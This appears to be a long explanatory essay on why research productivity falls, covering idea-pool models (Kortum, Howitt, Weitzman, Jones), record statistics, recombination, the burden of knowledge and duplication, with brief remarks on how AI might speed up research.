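We can therefore check the model against computer chips, whose returns to research of about 5 imply that β is 0.2. In a Pareto pool with that exponent, a design that beats the current best has a 63 per cent chance (10^(−0.2)) of being at least ten times better. Chips have never advanced in such leaps, so independent draws from a fixed pool can't explain both their fast growth and their small steps.

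Econometric estimates of the effect of research on productivity raise the opposite problem. According to Kortum, they generally put 1/β below 0.1. With values that low, the steps are plausibly small, but industrial research accounts for only 10 to 20 per cent of observed productivity growth.

Jones is uncomfortable assuming a Pareto pool without a reason. He shows that a thin-tailed pool is enough for exponential growth if recombination multiplies the number of draws.

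He also works out what kind of fixed pool of designs would let a constant number of researchers produce exponential growth, as in Romer's model. Its tail would have to be so heavy that the share of designs better than *x* falls only as 1/ln *x*. After a thousand draws, the best design would typically have a quality of e^1000, a number with 435 digits. Jones regards this case as an illustration of his method, not a realistic model of growth.

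### A pool that improves with the technology

Constant research can sustain constant growth much more easily if the pool itself improves. The economist Peter Howitt gives a simple version of this in *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model. A sector has *n* researchers, each of whom has λ ideas a year. (λ here has nothing to do with duplicated research.) The quality of an idea follows a Pareto distribution with exponent θ, and no idea is worse than *X*. If the best technology in use has quality *A*, the chance that an idea beats it is (*X*/*A*)^θ, so

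**innovations per year = nλ(X/A)^θ**

An innovation improves on the best technology by 1/(θ − 1) on average, however advanced that technology is. But if *X* is fixed, innovations become rarer as *A* rises, so growth slows toward zero.

Howitt objects that researchers in this version "are not keeping up with progress", because they go on searching the same old pool when the state of the art has moved on. In reality, he argues, they learn to aim at more advanced technologies than they would have thought of before. He therefore lets the worst idea improve in proportion to the best technology, so that *X* = χ*A*, where χ is a constant no greater than 1. *A* then cancels out:

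**innovations per year = nλχ^θ**

**growth rate = nλχ^θ/(θ − 1)**

Suppose researchers have 100 ideas a year, θ is 5, and the worst idea is a quarter as good as the best technology. Then one idea in 1,024 beats the best technology, so an innovation arrives about once a decade. Each innovation improves the technology by 25 per cent on average, so growth averages 2.4 per cent a year.

| Level of the best technology | Wait for an innovation if the pool is fixed | Wait if the pool keeps pace |
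|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 10 years | 10 years |
| 25 per cent higher | 31 years | 10 years |
| Twice as high | 328 years | 10 years |

Stated exactly, the steady-density assumption is that the chance of success stays constant only if the ideas researchers try improve by the same percentage as the technology does.

The pool could also improve more slowly than the technology. If *X* rises by *s* per cent whenever *A* rises by 1 per cent, the chance of success falls as *A*^(−θ(1−*s*)), and θ(1 − *s*) replaces β in the idea production function. This resolves the puzzle about chips. If θ = 5, improvements average 25 per cent, and a β of 0.2 means that the pool has improved 96 per cent as fast as the chips. The estimate of 2.4 for the US economy would then mean that its pool has improved about half as fast as its technology. The value of θ is only an example, but as long as improvements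 are fairly small, the pool for chips must have nearly kept pace with the chips.

### What could make the pool improve

One possible cause is basic research, which in Evenson and Kislev's model can raise the average quality of the designs in the pool. If it raises quality by the same amount every year and the number of trials stays constant, the technology eventually improves by that amount each year. Testing more designs brings the technology closer to what basic knowledge allows but doesn't speed up long-run progress. Researchers can also widen the pool, as the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines did by collecting 15,000 varieties of rice for breeders.

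Athletes, like designers, try to beat the best result so far. In 1975, according to *Records in stochastic processes* (2012), Yang modelled a growing number of athletes and showed that exponential growth leads to a constant rate of records. But *Records in a changing world* recounts that he estimated the number grew only 8 per cent from one Olympic Games to the next. At that rate, a new record would be set in an event about once every 13 or 14 Games, and Yang concluded that records were actually set more often. Ballerini and Resnick then modelled performances that improve steadily over time, which gives a constant rate of records even if the number of athletes doesn't grow.

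Kortum's patent figures limit how far the pool can have improved. Research employment rose steeply while patenting stayed flat, and *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* points out that patents per researcher would not have fallen if past research had improved the pool too strongly. In Howitt's version, by contrast, twice as many researchers produce twice as many innovations. So if patents are a fair measure of innovations, the pool can't have kept pace across the whole economy, even if it nearly did for chips.

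Jones rejects the idea of a shifting pool "at some philosophical level". He argues that the set of all technologies anyone could ever invent is fixed, and so is the quality of each. The set people can reach does change, since nobody could have invented the smartphone before telephones, radio and semiconductors. This doesn't contradict Howitt, whose pool contains only the ideas researchers would think of today.

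### How far research resembles independent draws

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested the record rule on 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks. The tasks span nine domains, including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks, data-science contests, Formula 1 racing and a laboratory experiment in which participants tried to improve a wheel. Every attempt has a score, so Yin and Wang could count how often an attempt beat all earlier ones.

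In all nine domains, the number of records grew faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts but more slowly than the number of attempts. So new attempts beat the previous best more often than independent draws from a fixed pool would, but the chance of success still declined. Records also came in bursts. The longer a task had gone without one, the longer the wait for the next tended to be. With independent draws, the time since the last record wouldn't help predict the time to the next.

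Some of these databases contain mainly published results, and researchers seldom publish failures, so records look more common per attempt than they are. But the same pattern appears in the contests, which also record failed submissions, so missing failures can't be the whole explanation.

Yin and Wang explain the pattern by distinguishing two kinds of attempt. In their model a solution has many components. A radical attempt redraws all of them at random. An incremental attempt starts from the best solution and redraws a single component, and once someone has improved that component the search moves on to the next. The number of records after *n* attempts then grows as

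**n/ln n**

Between a thousand attempts and a million, the number of successes grows about 500-fold. The success rate per attempt falls by only half, because the logarithm of the number of attempts doubles, so the density of successes stays close to steady. However, this result depends heavily on the model's assumption that the number of components is unlimited, so researchers never run out of parts to improve.

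In data-science contests where competitors kept their solutions secret, only the current record holder could see the best solution. Record holders went on setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly as 1/*n*, as it does for independent draws. Record holders are probably also better competitors, so access to the best solution may not explain the whole gap.

A series of programming contests provides a cleaner comparison because the organisers changed the rules. Everyone could see the leading solutions throughout the early contests, but in later ones the organisers hid them for the first two days. Yin and Wang found about 2.3 times as many records in the open phases as in the hidden phases over the same interval. This supports Howitt's argument that researchers keep up by starting from the state of the art, though the evidence comes from only 19 contests.

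These figures count every record equally, whether it is a tiny adjustment or a major advance. If the improvements get smaller as a contest goes on, the number of records can grow quickly while the best score barely changes. Yin and Wang's results therefore show that density falls more slowly than the record rule implies, but not how fast the technologies improved.

The sugar cane figures support the same conclusion. The second Barbados programme tested about 9,000 seedlings to get its first five successes and another 24,300 to get the next nine. Under the record rule, raising the total from 9,000 to 33,300 should produce 1.3 new records on average. These successes were not all records, because a variety can be commercially important without beating all the others, for instance if it suits a different soil. But the breeders also chose the parents of each cross, which the rule doesn't account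 for because it treats seedlings as independent draws.

Inventors also reject most bad ideas before testing them. Jones quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that useless combinations never occur to an inventor. Suppose that good judgement removes the worst 99 per cent of designs with no extra effort. Each test then achieves as much as a hundred blind ones, and in the exponential pool with θ = 1 the best design is eventually better by ln 100, or 4.6. But the pool is still fixed, so after *K* tests the chance that the next one sets a record is still about 1/*K*.

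One current research method does use independent draws. Researchers give a language model the same prompt repeatedly and keep the best program it writes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) finds this method competitive with elaborate systems that evolve programs over many generations. A second simple method shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully. According to the paper, methods that build on earlier attempts should do better where a solution needs step-by-step improvement, as in the kissing problem of finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

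## How discoveries open new ground to search

An invention can become a part of later inventions. Once engineers had the light bulb, they could design electric desk lamps, spotlights and headlights, which nobody could have looked for before. If nothing were added to the pool of possible discoveries, each discovery would leave fewer to make. But if each one opens up more possibilities than it uses up, discoveries may never become scarce.

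The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of growth on this idea in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compares research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plants to get new varieties. Researchers combine two existing ideas, and if the combination works, it joins the stock of ideas they can pair later.

### A hundred ideas and their pairs

The economist Matt Clancy works through the arithmetic in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. He starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 different pairs, and supposes that 1 per cent of pairs are viable. Testing them all yields 49 new ideas, so the stock rises to 149. Those make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new. The table continues in the same way, rounding down at each step. (Clancy rounds up once and gets 210 ideas in period 2, but his later figures match the table.)

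| Period | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | New viable ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.57 million | 15,720 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.53 million |

The stock grows by about half in each of the first three periods and more than ninefold in period 5. Clancy notes that income per person followed a similar path over the past two thousand years, growing slowly for a long time and then surging. He also describes a 2019 paper by Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, who argue that random tinkering with existing objects was bound to produce an industrial revolution somewhere eventually.

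However, the explosion depends on the share of pairs that are viable. A new idea can pair with every existing idea, so if 1 per cent of pairs are viable, it needs about 100 partners to produce one successor on average. Clancy's example starts with about that many ideas. If only 0.4 per cent of pairs were viable, a new idea would need 250 partners, and a field that started with 100 ideas would stall at fewer than 140.

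Clancy then supposes that each test costs $1 million. US output in 2020 was $21 trillion, so if the country did nothing but research, it could pay for 21 million tests a year. Testing every new pair in period 5 would take less than a tenth of a year's output, but testing every new pair in period 6 would take more than seven years' output. From then on, the number of untested pairs hardly matters, because researchers will never get through them all. Weitzman's main conclusion is that growth is ultimately limited by the ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, more than by the supply of potential ideas.

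Once tests are the limit, growth can be steady. Suppose an economy spends a share *s* of its output on tests that cost *c* each, a fraction *v* of the tests succeed, and each success adds *y* to annual output. Then

**growth rate of output = s · v · y / c**

If the economy spends 3 per cent of its output on tests that cost $1 million each, and 1 per cent of them succeed, a viable idea costs $100 million. If each viable idea adds $60 million to annual output, the economy grows by 1.8 per cent a year.

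Growth in this equation depends on *v*, the viable share of pairs, which is the discovery density. It doesn't depend on the number of possible pairs. If the viable share halves, growth halves too. With an endless supply of combinations, researchers always have something left to try, but it may not be as good as what they tried before. Clancy points out that steady growth in this model requires a constant viable share, which nothing guarantees. The share could fall because elaborate ideas are harder to combine, or rise because AI helps researchers find the good pairs. He says growth in Weitzman's model could stop if combining ideas gets harder and become infinite if it gets easier.

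### Recipes from a thin-tailed pool

Jones keeps Weitzman's combinations but lets them vary in quality. In his model an idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of *N* ingredients, so there are 2^*N* recipes. The quality of each recipe is an independent draw from a fixed pool. Most recipes are useless, and Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most combinations are surely like chicken ice cream. The economy uses the best recipe found so far.

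When researchers draw from a pool with an exponential tail, the best of *K* draws is typically ln *K*/θ, as the record-breaking model showed. Substituting 2^*N* for *K* gives

**best recipe = N · ln 2 / θ**

The quality of the best recipe therefore rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does quality, whereas an exponentially growing number of ordinary draws from the same pool would raise it only linearly.

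| Ingredients | Recipes | Best recipe, exponential tail (θ = 1) | Best recipe, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 13.9 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 27.7 | 7.0 |
| 80 | 1.2 trillion trillion | 55.5 | 10.2 |

If quality follows a bell curve, each doubling of the number of ingredients multiplies the best quality by a factor that approaches 1.41. When the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, technology eventually improves by 1 per cent a year.

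Good recipes still become rarer in this model. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes tested, which halves the discovery density per recipe, meaning the chance that the next recipe will beat the best so far. But each ingredient also adds twice as many new recipes as the one before it, so the discovery density per ingredient stays constant, at 0.69 improvements on average (ln 2) under the record rule.

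The bell curve, the exponential and several other common distributions give this result, but some thin-tailed distributions don't. In a lognormal pool, where the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, the growth rate rises exponentially. In a Gompertz pool, whose tail is thinner than a bell curve's, progress is only linear. Jones therefore still has to assume a tail from a particular family, though he no longer needs Kortum's Pareto tail.

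His model also requires more and more researchers. Researchers add the ingredients, and *N* grows exponentially only if the number of researchers does. If that number stopped growing, technology would improve by a smaller and smaller percentage each year, despite the astronomical number of recipes.

### Sorting the recipes

With 100 ingredients in use, the next one adds 2^100 recipes (about 10^30), and Jones assumes that researchers learn the quality of all of them. Clancy points out that this conflicts with Weitzman's model, where every test costs money. An economy can increase its research budget exponentially at best, but the number of recipes in Jones's model grows faster than that, so progress would slow down if researchers had to pay to test each one.

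Jones answers that researchers may be able to discard bad recipes with almost no effort. Chess grandmasters ignore most lines of play, yet they often find the same move as a computer that searches billions of positions. Only the improvements would then need serious work, and their number per researcher stays constant in the simplest version of his model. He adds that research teams have grown, perhaps because evaluating the best recipes takes more people.

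Each added ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so this sorting must become twice as selective to keep up. An expert who can reject 99 out of 100 recipes at a glance makes up for fewer than seven added ingredients. Jones doesn't explain why experts' judgement would improve as fast as the recipes multiply.

Clancy describes an earlier growth model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which this ability weakens as the combinations multiply, so progress slows but never stops. They doubt that AI could permanently remove the limit, because with enough ideas even a superhuman system could not search every combination. Clancy calculates that 266 ideas have about as many combinations as the observable universe has atoms. By comparison, the US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 subclasses. AI could still speed up discovery for a while in fields with too many combinations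 for people to search but not too many for computers.

Firms might also choose not to use AI to search more widely. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that use AI to combine ideas from distant fields. AI makes these risky combinations easier, but it also helps competitors overtake a successful firm sooner, so the combinations earn profits for less time. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms in the model may go back to combining similar ideas.

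### Whether valuable ideas have become more frequent

Jones's model and Kortum's can both produce steady growth, but they predict different flows of valuable ideas. In Kortum's Pareto pool, each new record improves the technology by the same percentage on average, so steady growth requires a constant number of records a year. In Jones's thin-tailed pool, the percentage shrinks, so the number of records a year must rise exponentially to keep growth steady.

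US inventors received 186,000 patents in 2019, up from the roughly 40,000 a year that Kortum set out to explain. Inventors from all countries received 390,000 US patents that year. Jones prefers the larger figure because growth depends on the ideas a country uses, wherever they come from. He says that in Kortum's model, the increase would imply eight times the rate of economic growth, which hasn't happened.

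However, patent counts also depend on the law and on what companies gain from patenting. After the legal reforms of recent decades, a patent granted in 2020 may not represent the same amount of invention as one granted in 1980. Jones concedes that the true number of new ideas could have been constant, so he also looks at other measures, including Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues' count of breakthrough patents. They used machine learning to find patents whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

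| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough patents | 1900–1980 | 4 times as many |
| Breakthrough patents | 1980–2002 | about 8 times as many |
| Patents in 129 technology classes | 1950–1990 | up 3.6 per cent a year on average, with only 8 classes declining |
| Academic publications | 1970–2020 | up 3.3 to 4.4 per cent a year, depending on the database |

The breakthrough series doesn't fit either model well. It rose until the end of the 1930s, fell sharply during the Second World War and was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980. Research staff was growing fast in those three decades, so the stability resembles Kortum's prediction. The steep rise after 1980 looks more like Jones's, but it coincides with the legal changes whose effects the measure is supposed to avoid. Much of the rise also came from computers and electronics, where breakthrough patents grew by 9.1 per cent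 a year from 1950, compared with 2.0 per cent for the rest.

Publication counts have a different weakness. The simplest version of Jones's model predicts a constant number of new ideas per researcher, but the number of papers per researcher would also stay constant if journals simply printed what a growing profession wrote. A sharper test would measure whether each new idea improves its technology by a smaller percentage than earlier ones did. Jones thinks the evidence favours his model on balance, but says economists need better measures of ideas.

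The evidence that inventors recombine existing technologies is firmer. Jones cites research by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 per cent in the 1800s to more than 75 per cent in recent decades. More than 80 per cent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents.

New drugs can be studied more closely, because chemists can break a molecule down into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that give it its properties. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) did this for patented anti-allergy drugs. Of the new drugs between 1990 and 2010, 79 per cent combined known groups in a new way and 13 per cent contained a group found in no earlier drug. Drugs with new groups became rarer over time, while recombinations became more common.

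So building blocks have become harder to find in this field, but companies have kept combining them into new drugs. Using a growth model fitted to these data, Teng finds that without recombination, growth would be 80 per cent lower in the short run and eventually fall to zero. The long-run result depends on the model's assumption that new groups keep getting scarcer.

Teng's data also suggest that drugs with new groups are the more valuable kind of innovation. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, they brought a larger rise in the company's share price and more citations from later patents. The average value of new drugs could therefore fall even if their number stays steady. Jones's result also requires the number of ingredients to grow exponentially, which isn't happening in this field if new groups are getting scarcer.

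### Circuits built from circuits

In practice, one successful recipe often leads to similar ones, so recipes are not the unrelated draws that Jones assumes. Arthur and Polak (2004) simulated this process in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, using logic circuits, which turn input bits (zeros and ones) into output bits. Most runs began with a single component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The program also had a list of needs, which were useful functions ranging from negation to adding two 8-bit numbers.

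At each step, the program wired together between 2 and 12 existing components at random. It kept a new circuit if the circuit came closer to meeting some need than any earlier one, or did the same job at a lower cost. Each circuit it kept then became a component for later circuits.

The program found simple functions first, in an order that varied between runs. Progress was slow at first and later came in clusters. For example, soon after the program found a circuit for OR, it found versions for three, four and five bits. It also found a circuit that added 2-bit numbers but got the lowest digit wrong, and later made a working 2-bit adder by attaching parts that corrected the error. The most complex circuits it found within 250,000 steps included a 4-bit adder.

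Arthur and Polak then changed the list of needs. A full adder, listed in the table, adds two bits and a carried digit, so it is the natural building block for adding longer numbers.

| Needs on the list | Result |
|---|---|
| The general list | Some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find a 4-bit adder |
| Only needs that help to build adders | An 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps |
| The same needs without the full adder | No 2-bit adder in a million steps |

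An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and more than 10^177,554 functions have that format. Random wiring would almost certainly never find the right one. The program found it because it was rewarded for partial success each time it met an intermediate need. With the shorter list of needs, it produced adders quickly but had a narrower range of components for other purposes.

Intermediate inventions also have to be useful for building more complex ones. When Arthur and Polak replaced the complex needs with random functions of the same size, the program often failed to reach them. Random functions also worked less well as intermediate needs. The method depends on complex functions repeating simpler ones in a regular pattern, as an adder for long numbers repeats the adder for single digits.

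Arthur and Polak acknowledge that inventors rarely combine things at random and aren't given a list of needs to meet. Their simulation still shows that a technology can be out of reach in one decade and easy to find in the next because someone has solved a smaller problem in the meantime. Estimates of difficulty that ignore such steps will be far too high. But the simulation's list of needs was finite, so we can't tell from it whether progress would have continued at the same pace.

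### Foraging and mining

Scott Alexander compares scientists to foragers who have just set up camp. They strip the nearest ground first, so they have to walk further each day to find food. Unusually tall foragers can still pick fruit near the camp that nobody else could reach, just as brilliant scientists can still make discoveries in a well-searched field. On this view, early scientists should make more discoveries than later ones, make them at a younger age and more often be amateurs. Alexander makes an exception for fields that earlier generations had no way of entering.

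A reply to Alexander treats that exception as the rule, comparing science to mining. Miners start in a small cave and dig outwards, exposing more rock as they remove it. In the same way, researchers' results give others new questions and new tools. How much rock the miners expose depends on the number of dimensions. In a one-dimensional mine, the exposed face stays the same size, so extra miners barely help. In two dimensions, the face gets longer as the hole grows, and in higher dimensions it grows even faster.

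We can put this into the equations used for compounding. If miners have removed a volume *V* in *D* dimensions, the exposed face is proportional to *V*^((*D*−1)/*D*). Suppose that there are always enough miners to work the whole face, and that the rock gets no harder. Then

**dV/dt = k · V^((D−1)/D), so V eventually grows as t^D**

The pace is constant in one dimension, grows in proportion to time in two and grows as the square of time in three. In higher dimensions it also rises over time, but never exponentially. The pace rises only if the number of miners grows with the rock face. With a fixed number of miners, it stays constant in any number of dimensions, because the new rock gives more people room to work but doesn't make any of them faster.

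The frontier grows in both analogies, since the edge of the foragers' stripped ground also gets longer, but they differ in how people reach it. Foragers walk the whole way out every day, while miners use tunnels that others have dug, because the mining analogy assumes that learning a result is much quicker than discovering it. Its example of a short tunnel is machine learning, where building the specialised chips was extremely hard but a capable newcomer can learn enough to contribute in a year or two.

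The mining analogy may also explain why science might seem slower than it is. People have worked on the famous old questions for centuries, so those still open are the hard ones. Someone who judges progress by them will miss the easier questions that recent work has exposed. How many of these easier questions there are depends on the number of dimensions, which the analogy's author believes is high but admits to being unable to prove.

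### Chollet on new paradigms

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet anticipates the objection that new fields replenish the supply of discoveries. He accepts that the invention of the transistor created the field of transistor applications, but he treats such paradigm shifts as discoveries from a finite pool of their own. As the number of researchers grows exponentially, they find more and more shifts with less and less impact, so he expects the supply of ordinary discoveries to grow only linearly.

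He supports this by applying his model of a single field to paradigms, without data on paradigm shifts. If effort grows exponentially, that model yields exponential progress until the pool runs low, as the square-root formula showed. But if researchers can combine new paradigms with old ones to form further paradigms, as Weitzman's model suggests, there is no reason to assume a fixed pool.

Progress need not be linear even if new fields open at a constant rate. Under the thinning equation with *q* = ½ and total effort doubling every decade, a single field yields 10 discoveries in the first century and another 10 in the second. If a new field opens at the start of every decade and the effort is divided equally among all the fields, together they yield about 67 discoveries in the first century and nearly 250 in the second. Each new field adds easy discoveries, while the older ones keep producing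 because the effort spent on them keeps growing.

Progress is limited to a linear pace if every field contains a fixed number of discoveries and researchers eventually find them all. Chollet assumes that fields are finite, so his conclusion can hold in the very long run. How soon it would apply depends on how many discoveries a field contains.

Chollet also advises young researchers to look for new paradigms, because he thinks this brings far more impact for the same effort. If he is right, moving people out of old fields and into the search for new ones could speed up science for a time.

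## Costs that rise even if ideas stay plentiful

Researchers can become less productive even if discoveries are as common as ever. Suppose one possibility in a hundred is a discovery and always will be. A researcher who examines 100 possibilities a year makes one discovery a year. If the preparation or equipment later becomes so demanding that the same researcher can examine only 50 a year, the discoveries come every two years, so research productivity has halved even though discovery density hasn't changed. The same happens if a rival was already testing half of the 100.

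Thinning depends on the ideas that remain, whereas these costs depend partly on who is searching. An AI system might escape some of them.

### The burden of knowledge

Before researchers can add to a field, they have to learn what others have found, and the amount to learn grows as the field advances. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, whose growth models appear above) calls this the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), he argues that newcomers can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues. His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, probably the only person in the world who did.

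Jones looked for these responses in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The patents don't give inventors' ages, so he matched names and postcodes against a public website and found about 56,000 birth dates.

| Measure | Trend | Technology categories that show it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent, 1975–1999 | from 1.73 to 2.33, up 35 per cent | 36 of 36 |
| Age at first patent, 1985–1999 | up 0.66 years per decade | 29 of 36 |
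| Chance that a lone inventor's next patent is in a different field, 1975–1993 | down about 6 per cent per decade | 34 of 36 |

The last measure covers only lone inventors, because a team's patent may reflect a colleague's expertise. The age data are the weakest of the three because they cover only 7.5 per cent of US inventors, all of whom had received at least one patent without assigning the rights to an employer, though the trend remains after controlling for this.

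Jones also compared fields at a given time. He measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them have larger teams, and their inventors are less likely to change fields. Drug patents average 2.9 inventors, and patents for amusement devices average 1.4. But inventors get their first patent at about 29 in almost every field, however deep it is. In Jones's model, this happens because people move between fields until all of them pay equally well. People in every field then get the same amount of education, so those in deep fields learn a narrower part of their field. A more mundane explanation is that universities award degrees at similar ages in most subjects.

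The most celebrated scientists have also started later. Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, reports that the average age at which Nobel laureates did their prizewinning work rose by 5.8 years over the twentieth century. About half of the rise came from the ageing of the scientific population, and the rest from a fall in great achievements by people in their twenties and early thirties. Laureates who had to make up years of education lost to the world wars also produced their achievements unusually late, which suggests that training determines when a research career starts.

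The late start can't explain much of the fall in research productivity. A delay that grows by 0.66 years per decade shortens a forty-year career by about a sixth over a century. Larger teams matter more. In a 2004 draft of *The Burden of Knowledge*, Jones noted that patents per US research worker had fallen by about half since 1975, and judged this roughly consistent with the growth of teams. US teams grew by 17 per cent per decade. If each inventor took part in as many patents as before, that growth would lower patents per inventor by just under a third over 24 years, which is a good part of the fall but not all of it.

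### How the burden imitates thinning

In Jones's growth model, the burden slows growth in the same way as the fishing out of ideas. His result can be translated into the idea production function. Let a researcher with a given breadth of knowledge add to the technology level *A* in proportion to *A*^χ. Let this contribution also be proportional to the researcher's breadth raised to the power *m*, and let breadth shrink as *A*^(−*w*). The exponent β is then

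**β = (1 − χ) + m·w**

The first term describes how plentiful ideas are, and the second is the burden. When χ = 1, ideas do not thin out, because a researcher of constant breadth always improves the technology by the same percentage. But if *m* = 1 and *w* = ½, each doubling of the technology still cuts growth per researcher by 29 per cent. An economist who saw only the number of researchers and the growth rate would estimate a β of ½ and might conclude that ideas were running out.

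To tell the two apart, we have to look at how researchers work. A thinning supply of ideas gives them no obvious reason to start later, specialise or form larger teams. The 2004 draft considers competition for patents as another explanation. Competition might well lead companies to use larger teams, but it doesn't easily explain why inventors start later, or why even those who work alone have specialised.

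One of Jones's results is compatible with ideas becoming scarcer. Specialists should be in demand for more projects, so the time between each inventor's patents should shrink, but it shows no clear trend in the data. Inventors may therefore be getting ideas less often, and Jones accepts that narrower expertise, scarcer ideas or more competition could each be the reason.

Quantum mechanics provides a sharper test, because it changed what a physicist had to know. Jones and Bruce Weinberg found that while the theory was taking shape, physics laureates received their doctorates and did their great work at younger and younger ages. Both ages were lowest in the late 1920s, once the theory was established, and then rose again. In other fields they rose throughout. Ideas becoming scarcer would not by itself shorten anyone's training. However, the revolution also gave physicists many new problems,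 so their early achievements may owe as much to those problems as to having less to learn.

### What researchers don't have to learn

The size of the burden is disputed, since people can use knowledge without learning it. A biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one, and a programmer doesn't need to know how to manufacture a chip. Specialists put what they know into tools and sell them to other specialists, who can then work faster. On this view, only knowledge that nobody can build into a tool is a burden, and specialisation isn't evidence that research has become harder.

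The number of publications is therefore a poor measure of the burden. By Jones's figures, the number of articles published each year doubles about every 13 years, so someone who reads a fixed number each year covers half the share they did 13 years earlier. But the reader never needed most of those articles. New theories can also make old knowledge unnecessary. Once Kepler had described the planets' orbits as ellipses, astronomers no longer had to master Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles. Jones accepts that a scientific revolution could reduce the burden, and so could better teaching.

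Another objection is that careers start later and teams grow because of how universities and funders behave, for example if they favour established scientists. This may partly explain both trends in academia. But Jones found that patent teams had grown under every type of owner, including companies and governments, so university customs can't be the whole explanation.

More recent studies of scientific papers fit the burden-of-knowledge explanation less well. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) estimates that team size grew by 37 per cent between 2010 and 2022 in a sample of 38,285 papers, while the breadth of established contributors changed only modestly, which suggests that teams can keep growing without their members becoming much narrower. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) finds that teams with a larger share of beginners produce more disruptive work, which changes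 the direction of its field. We would expect the opposite if such work mainly required mastery of past knowledge.

However, *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) supports Jones's premise that breadth within one person is valuable. Across 49 million publications by 3 million scientists, teams with more generalists produced more innovative research, even after allowing for the diversity of knowledge in the team. So a group of specialists doesn't seem to fully replace people who know several fields. These are correlations, though, and bold projects may attract beginners and generalists.

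AI systems would remove much of this burden. Once a company has trained a model, it can run many copies without training each one, and a single model can cover more fields than any person. But each copy would still have to absorb what the others discover after training. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models researchers who divide their time between producing new knowledge and learning from others. In the model, knowledge advances faster as the community grows, but each additional member adds less, and the best use of researchers' time shifts from innovating toward learning. A large population of AI researchers would presumably read faster than people, but it could face the same trade-off.

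### Duplication

When more people search at the same time, more of them find the same things. Suppose 100 discoveries are within reach in a given year. Each researcher makes one of them at random, and nobody hears about the others' results until the end of the year. Forty researchers will make about 33 different discoveries, and eighty will make about 55, or 67 per cent more. If another 100 discoveries come within reach every year, ideas never become scarcer, but each researcher in the larger group still contributes less.

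This is what a λ below 1 means in the idea production function. With λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 68 per cent (2^0.75 ≈ 1.68) and lowers output per researcher by 16 per cent. λ can vary. In the example, going from 10 researchers to 20 raises the number of different discoveries by 90 per cent, because researchers there rarely make the same discovery.

| Researchers | Output with λ = 0.75 | Output per researcher |
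|---|---|---|
| 1 times as many | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.68 | 0.84 |
| 4 times | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| 18 times | 8.7 | 0.49 |
| 100 times | 31.6 | 0.32 |

The row for 18 times as many researchers corresponds to computer chips between 1971 and 2014. Duplication at this level would have halved progress per researcher, but it actually fell to an eighteenth. If duplication were the only obstacle, chips would have been improving almost nine times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, but the rate had hardly changed. Duplication alone can explain a flat growth rate only if the additional researchers achieved nothing, so something else must have become harder as the technology advanced.

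A low λ could also have causes other than duplication. At the conference described on Slate Star Codex, some participants suggested that only the best researchers make progress and that they were already in the field, so expansion brings in people who add little. Alexander thinks this can't be the whole explanation, because part of the increase in researchers comes from population growth, which should have produced proportionally more brilliant people.

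Duplication depends on how many people are searching now, while thinning depends on how much has already been found. If a field with λ = 0.75 lost half its researchers, each of the others would immediately get about 19 per cent more done, because they would repeat less of each other's work. Under thinning they would gain nothing, since the easy discoveries would still be gone. The best evidence for telling the two apart therefore comes from sudden expansions and cuts in research, and from records of how often separate teams make the same discovery.

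Steady growth in research is much less informative, because the number of researchers and the stock of discoveries rise together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, while Bloom and colleagues' values are 1 and 3.1. The ratio λ/β is almost the same in both cases, about 0.3, so both pairs imply nearly the same long-run growth. They imply different growth when research effort suddenly jumps, as it might with AI.

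Separate estimates of the effects suggest substantial duplication. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews by Neves and Sequeira that pool earlier estimates. One finds fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, which could reflect duplication, and the other finds only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas. But some of the underlying studies measure research by spending and others by staff, and many measure its output by patents, a flawed measure, as described earlier.

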